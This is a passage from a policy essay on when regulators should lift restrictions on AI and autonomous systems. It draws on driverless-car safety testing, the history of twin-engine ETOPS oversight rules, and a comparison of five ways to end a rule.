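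Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, and accepted that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### When old evidence stops counting

Both calculations assume that every trial tested the same system. But a company will update its software many times while driving 275 million miles, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Newer versions of ChatGPT, for example, sometimes invented more citations than older ones. If the count restarted with every update, no company would ever finish, but ignoring updates would let a company pass with one system and sell a different one.

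How much this matters depends on how hard the test is to repeat. A developer can run 1,500 citations through a new model in an afternoon, so a court that wanted to rely on such a test could require it for every version. Nobody can repeat 275 million miles of driving for every update. A regulator could instead require every version to be tested on a fixed set of difficult simulated scenarios, and monitor the injury rate on the road for changes.

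The conditions a system operates in can change even when its software doesn't. Driving tests in dry Phoenix provide little evidence about performance on a flooded road, and a chatbot that doctors tested with tidy case notes may do worse with patients who leave things out. The standard a system is compared against can change too. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. The criteria for lifting a restriction should therefore specify the software version and the conditions tested, and list the changes that require a new test.

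### How twin-engine aircraft got permission to cross oceans

Aviation has the best-documented example of regulators loosening a restriction as a flaw, in this case engine failure, became less common. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that aircraft piston engines in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 hours. A twin-engine aircraft with one failed engine had to land before the other failed. From 1936, American airlines had to show that routes flown by twin-engine aircraft had landing fields at least every 100 miles.

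The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Scheduled Interstate Air Carrier Certification and Operation Rules* (1953) then introduced the 60-minute rule. Aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, calculated at the speed they could fly with one engine out. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than piston engines. In the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the board's successor as safety regulator, exempted three-engine jets from the limit but kept it for two-engine aircraft.

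In 1977 the FAA allowed some twin-engine flights over the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes from an airport, because the area had good weather and plenty of airports. Boeing asked for a wider change in 1980. The FAA's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine aircraft fly long routes over water. He worried more about whether one engine could keep the aircraft flying and also power its other systems, including ice protection, than about the engines themselves. Boeing responded by adding a fourth electrical generator and improving fire suppression in the hold, and DeSantis reports that Helms had softened by the time he left in January 1984.

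According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency published a way in June 1985 for airlines to get approval to fly twin-engine airplanes up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes on December 30, 1988. The FAA normally assessed an aircraft and its engine type only after 250,000 engine-hours of service. Approval for 120 minutes required an in-flight engine shutdown rate of no more than about 0.05 per 1,000 hours. Approval for 180 minutes required a rate of no more than 0.02 and a year of service at 120 minutes. Each airline also had to qualify separately.

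A rough calculation shows why the limits could widen. If each engine fails r times an hour, one of the two fails 2r times an hour. The probability that the other fails during a diversion of T hours is rT, so a double failure happens 2r²T times an hour. This assumes that the engines fail independently and that the first failure always comes at the worst point of the route.

| Limit | Engine failures per 1,000 hours | Flying hours per double failure |
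|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, piston engines in 1952 | 0.25 | 8 million |
| 120 minutes, 1985 standard | 0.05 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes, 1988 standard | 0.02 | about 420 million |

The first row matches the figure DeSantis gives for 1952. Because r is squared, engines that are five times as reliable make a double failure 25 times less likely, which more than offsets the effect of flying twice the distance.

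A 1987 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the FAA had commissioned, criticized the process. It found that the available risk models lacked "rigor or detail" (quoted by DeSantis) and that the limits assumed still air, although a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more. A longer diversion could outlast the fire suppression, which might last only a few minutes beyond the official limit. The FAA at first resisted a request to release the report, and pilots got it a year later.

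In May 1995 the FAA went further and approved Boeing's new 777 for 180 minutes before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing had to show that its design avoided faults that had caused trouble in earlier aircraft, and its tests included eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. European regulators offered only 120 minutes at first. In 2003 a United Airlines 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

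DeSantis thinks this approval worked without a service record because engineers already knew how new jet engines tended to fail and could test for those faults. Boeing's 787 also used large lithium-ion batteries, which were much less familiar in aviation. Regulators grounded all 787s in January 2013 after two serious battery failures.

### How the FAA watches the engines, and how it reimposed a limit

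After approval, manufacturers still track the shutdown rate across all aircraft of a given type worldwide, and the FAA can order repairs, shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw approval if the rate rises too far. The rate kept falling, however. Before 1985 the FAA considered 0.02 the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 engines had reached 0.01 or lower.

The FAA also had to deal with small samples. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 hours, which puts it above a limit of 0.01 for twelve months. An airline with a hundred such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore doesn't revoke an airline's approval just because its rate is high. It makes the airline investigate each shutdown, and acts if the airline's corrections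 aren't working or the shutdowns share a cause.

In April 2018 the FAA reimposed a limit after new evidence. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) restricted extended flights by 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. Rolls-Royce had reported that long periods at high thrust could make an engine fail before the aircraft finished its diversion. After one engine fails, the other has to work harder, so the two failures would no longer have been independent. The affected aircraft could keep flying, but AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that they had to stay within 140 minutes of an airport, down from 330.

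### What AI doesn't have

Engine shutdowns are easy to count because the crew know when one happens, airlines have to report it, and flight hours are recorded. But an invented citation that no judge notices never enters a database, and neither does an unfair rejection by a hiring tool. Regulators have a list of Waymo's failures at closed lanes, but no count of how often its cars handled them correctly.

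Engineers can usually find out why an engine stopped and change the part or the maintenance that caused it. The FAA listed these corrections in a document for each aircraft type, and airlines had to apply them. A language model that invents a case rarely has a single faulty part to replace. Its developer can retrain it, but that changes the whole system, so some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Engine types also stay in service for decades, while the insurer in the example might get a new model every few months.

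An aircraft's second engine is a backup that fails for mostly different reasons than the first, unless a mechanic has made the same mistake on both. AI backups are often much weaker. Ten copies of a model share the same flaws, and a person who checks a model's work may be swayed by it. Looking up a citation in a database is closer to a second engine, because the database doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Unlike aircraft engines, AI agents also face opponents who are trying to make them fail.

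DeSantis credits the success of the twin-engine rules largely to a demanding regulator with technical expertise and a manufacturer that would lose badly from a crash. AI developers have some of the same incentive to avoid failures, but their regulators are much further behind the FAA. The FAA could check Boeing's reliability figures, whereas EU authorities still have no harmonised standard for measuring a hiring tool's accuracy.

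### Does waiting for near-perfection cost lives?

A restriction also does harm if it keeps people from using something better than what they have. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

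The argument for releasing driverless cars early is strongest if early use makes them improve faster. If 35,000 people die on the roads each year and driverless cars cover a tenth of all miles, cars that are 10% safer would save 350 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,150. Releasing the first kind ten years early would save 3,500 lives. Replacing them with the second kind two years sooner would save another 5,600. An early release would have much less benefit if companies could learn as much from simulation and supervised driving.

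RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already raised the objection that public backlash after a crash involving unready technology could stop the industry. With the same invented figures, a backlash that delayed the 90% safer cars by one year would cancel nine years of benefit from the 10% safer ones. But nobody can forecast a backlash well, and a regulator who gives it too much weight could use it to justify almost any delay.

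A bigger difficulty is knowing whether the cars really are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that showing this from deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Showing it from injuries would take about 720 million, still more than twice what Waymo has driven. A company might sincerely believe that its cars were 10% safer when they were 10% more dangerous, and releasing them early would then cause more deaths. A 50% threshold would be much easier to verify. So there is a good case for asking for more than a bare improvement, even if Kalra and Groves are right about the harm of waiting.

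The argument also depends on how bad the alternative is. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so each year of delay in allowing safer self-driving cars means more deaths. Delay does less harm when lawyers have to write briefs without AI or employers have to go without emotion recognition. Medicine is closer to driving, since a patient who can't see a doctor may be better off with imperfect software than with nothing.

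### Five ways to end a rule

| Way of ending | Suits a flaw when | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Failures are easy to count and tests are cheap | Developers may train for the test | Virginia's 98% accuracy requirement for police face recognition |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers might otherwise never return to it | The date comes whether or not there is evidence | Virginia's 2022 law |
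| Periodic review | Evidence builds up slowly | Reviewers may have no data, or no duty to act | The EU's yearly review of its lists |
| Staged widening, with power to reimpose | Use can grow in small steps | It needs an expert regulator for years | Twin-engine aircraft |
| Technology-neutral replacement | Someone can check the result | It fails if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one | Florida's rule on accurate citations |

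The error rate that restores a restriction should be well above the rate that lifts it, or chance variation in test results will cause the rule to switch on and off. If a court lifted a restriction at an error rate of 0.2% and restored it at 0.21%, a few more wrong citations in a test could change everyone's duties. It would be better to restore it only if a large new test showed an error rate above, say, 0.5%. The tester should also use new questions each time and keep them from the developer.

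An expiry date on a ban lets people start using the system even if nobody has fixed it, while an expiry date on a permission, as in Virginia, brings the ban back even if the system has become excellent. Lawmakers should choose between them according to which mistake would be worse, and let the permission expire if harm from the system would be hard to undo. One advantage of dates, like those the EU set for its high-risk duties, is that nobody can argue about whether they have passed.

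A moratorium is a temporary ban meant to allow time to work on a problem. Like any restriction with an expiry date, it can end before the flaw is fixed, so it is useful only if someone has the money, access and duty to study the problem while the ban lasts.

Kalra and Paddock propose building that study into periodic review, an approach they call planned adaptive regulation. The regulator designs the rule to produce new knowledge, for example through pilot studies. A safety board then reviews the results on a fixed schedule and updates the requirements. The EU also holds a review every year, but it does not include pilot studies.

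Widening permitted use in stages lets each stage produce the record needed for the next. Airlines flew for a year with a 120-minute diversion limit before they asked for 180. Stages also make mistakes easier to correct. Withdrawing all 787s with the affected engines would have disrupted far more flights than shortening their permitted diversions, and a regulator who can tighten a limit slightly is more likely to act in time. The insurer could also widen use in stages, starting with routine letters and moving on to disputed claims once it had 600 letters without an error.

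This method works less well where use doesn't divide naturally into steps. A court can't gradually permit lawyers to cite invented cases, so a technology-neutral rule like Florida's suits courts better. A hospital can't rely on such a rule for a 24-hour risk score, because the patient's outcome comes too late to correct the advice. The hospital needs evidence about the tool before using the score, and a rule that requires good results from doctors won't produce that evidence.
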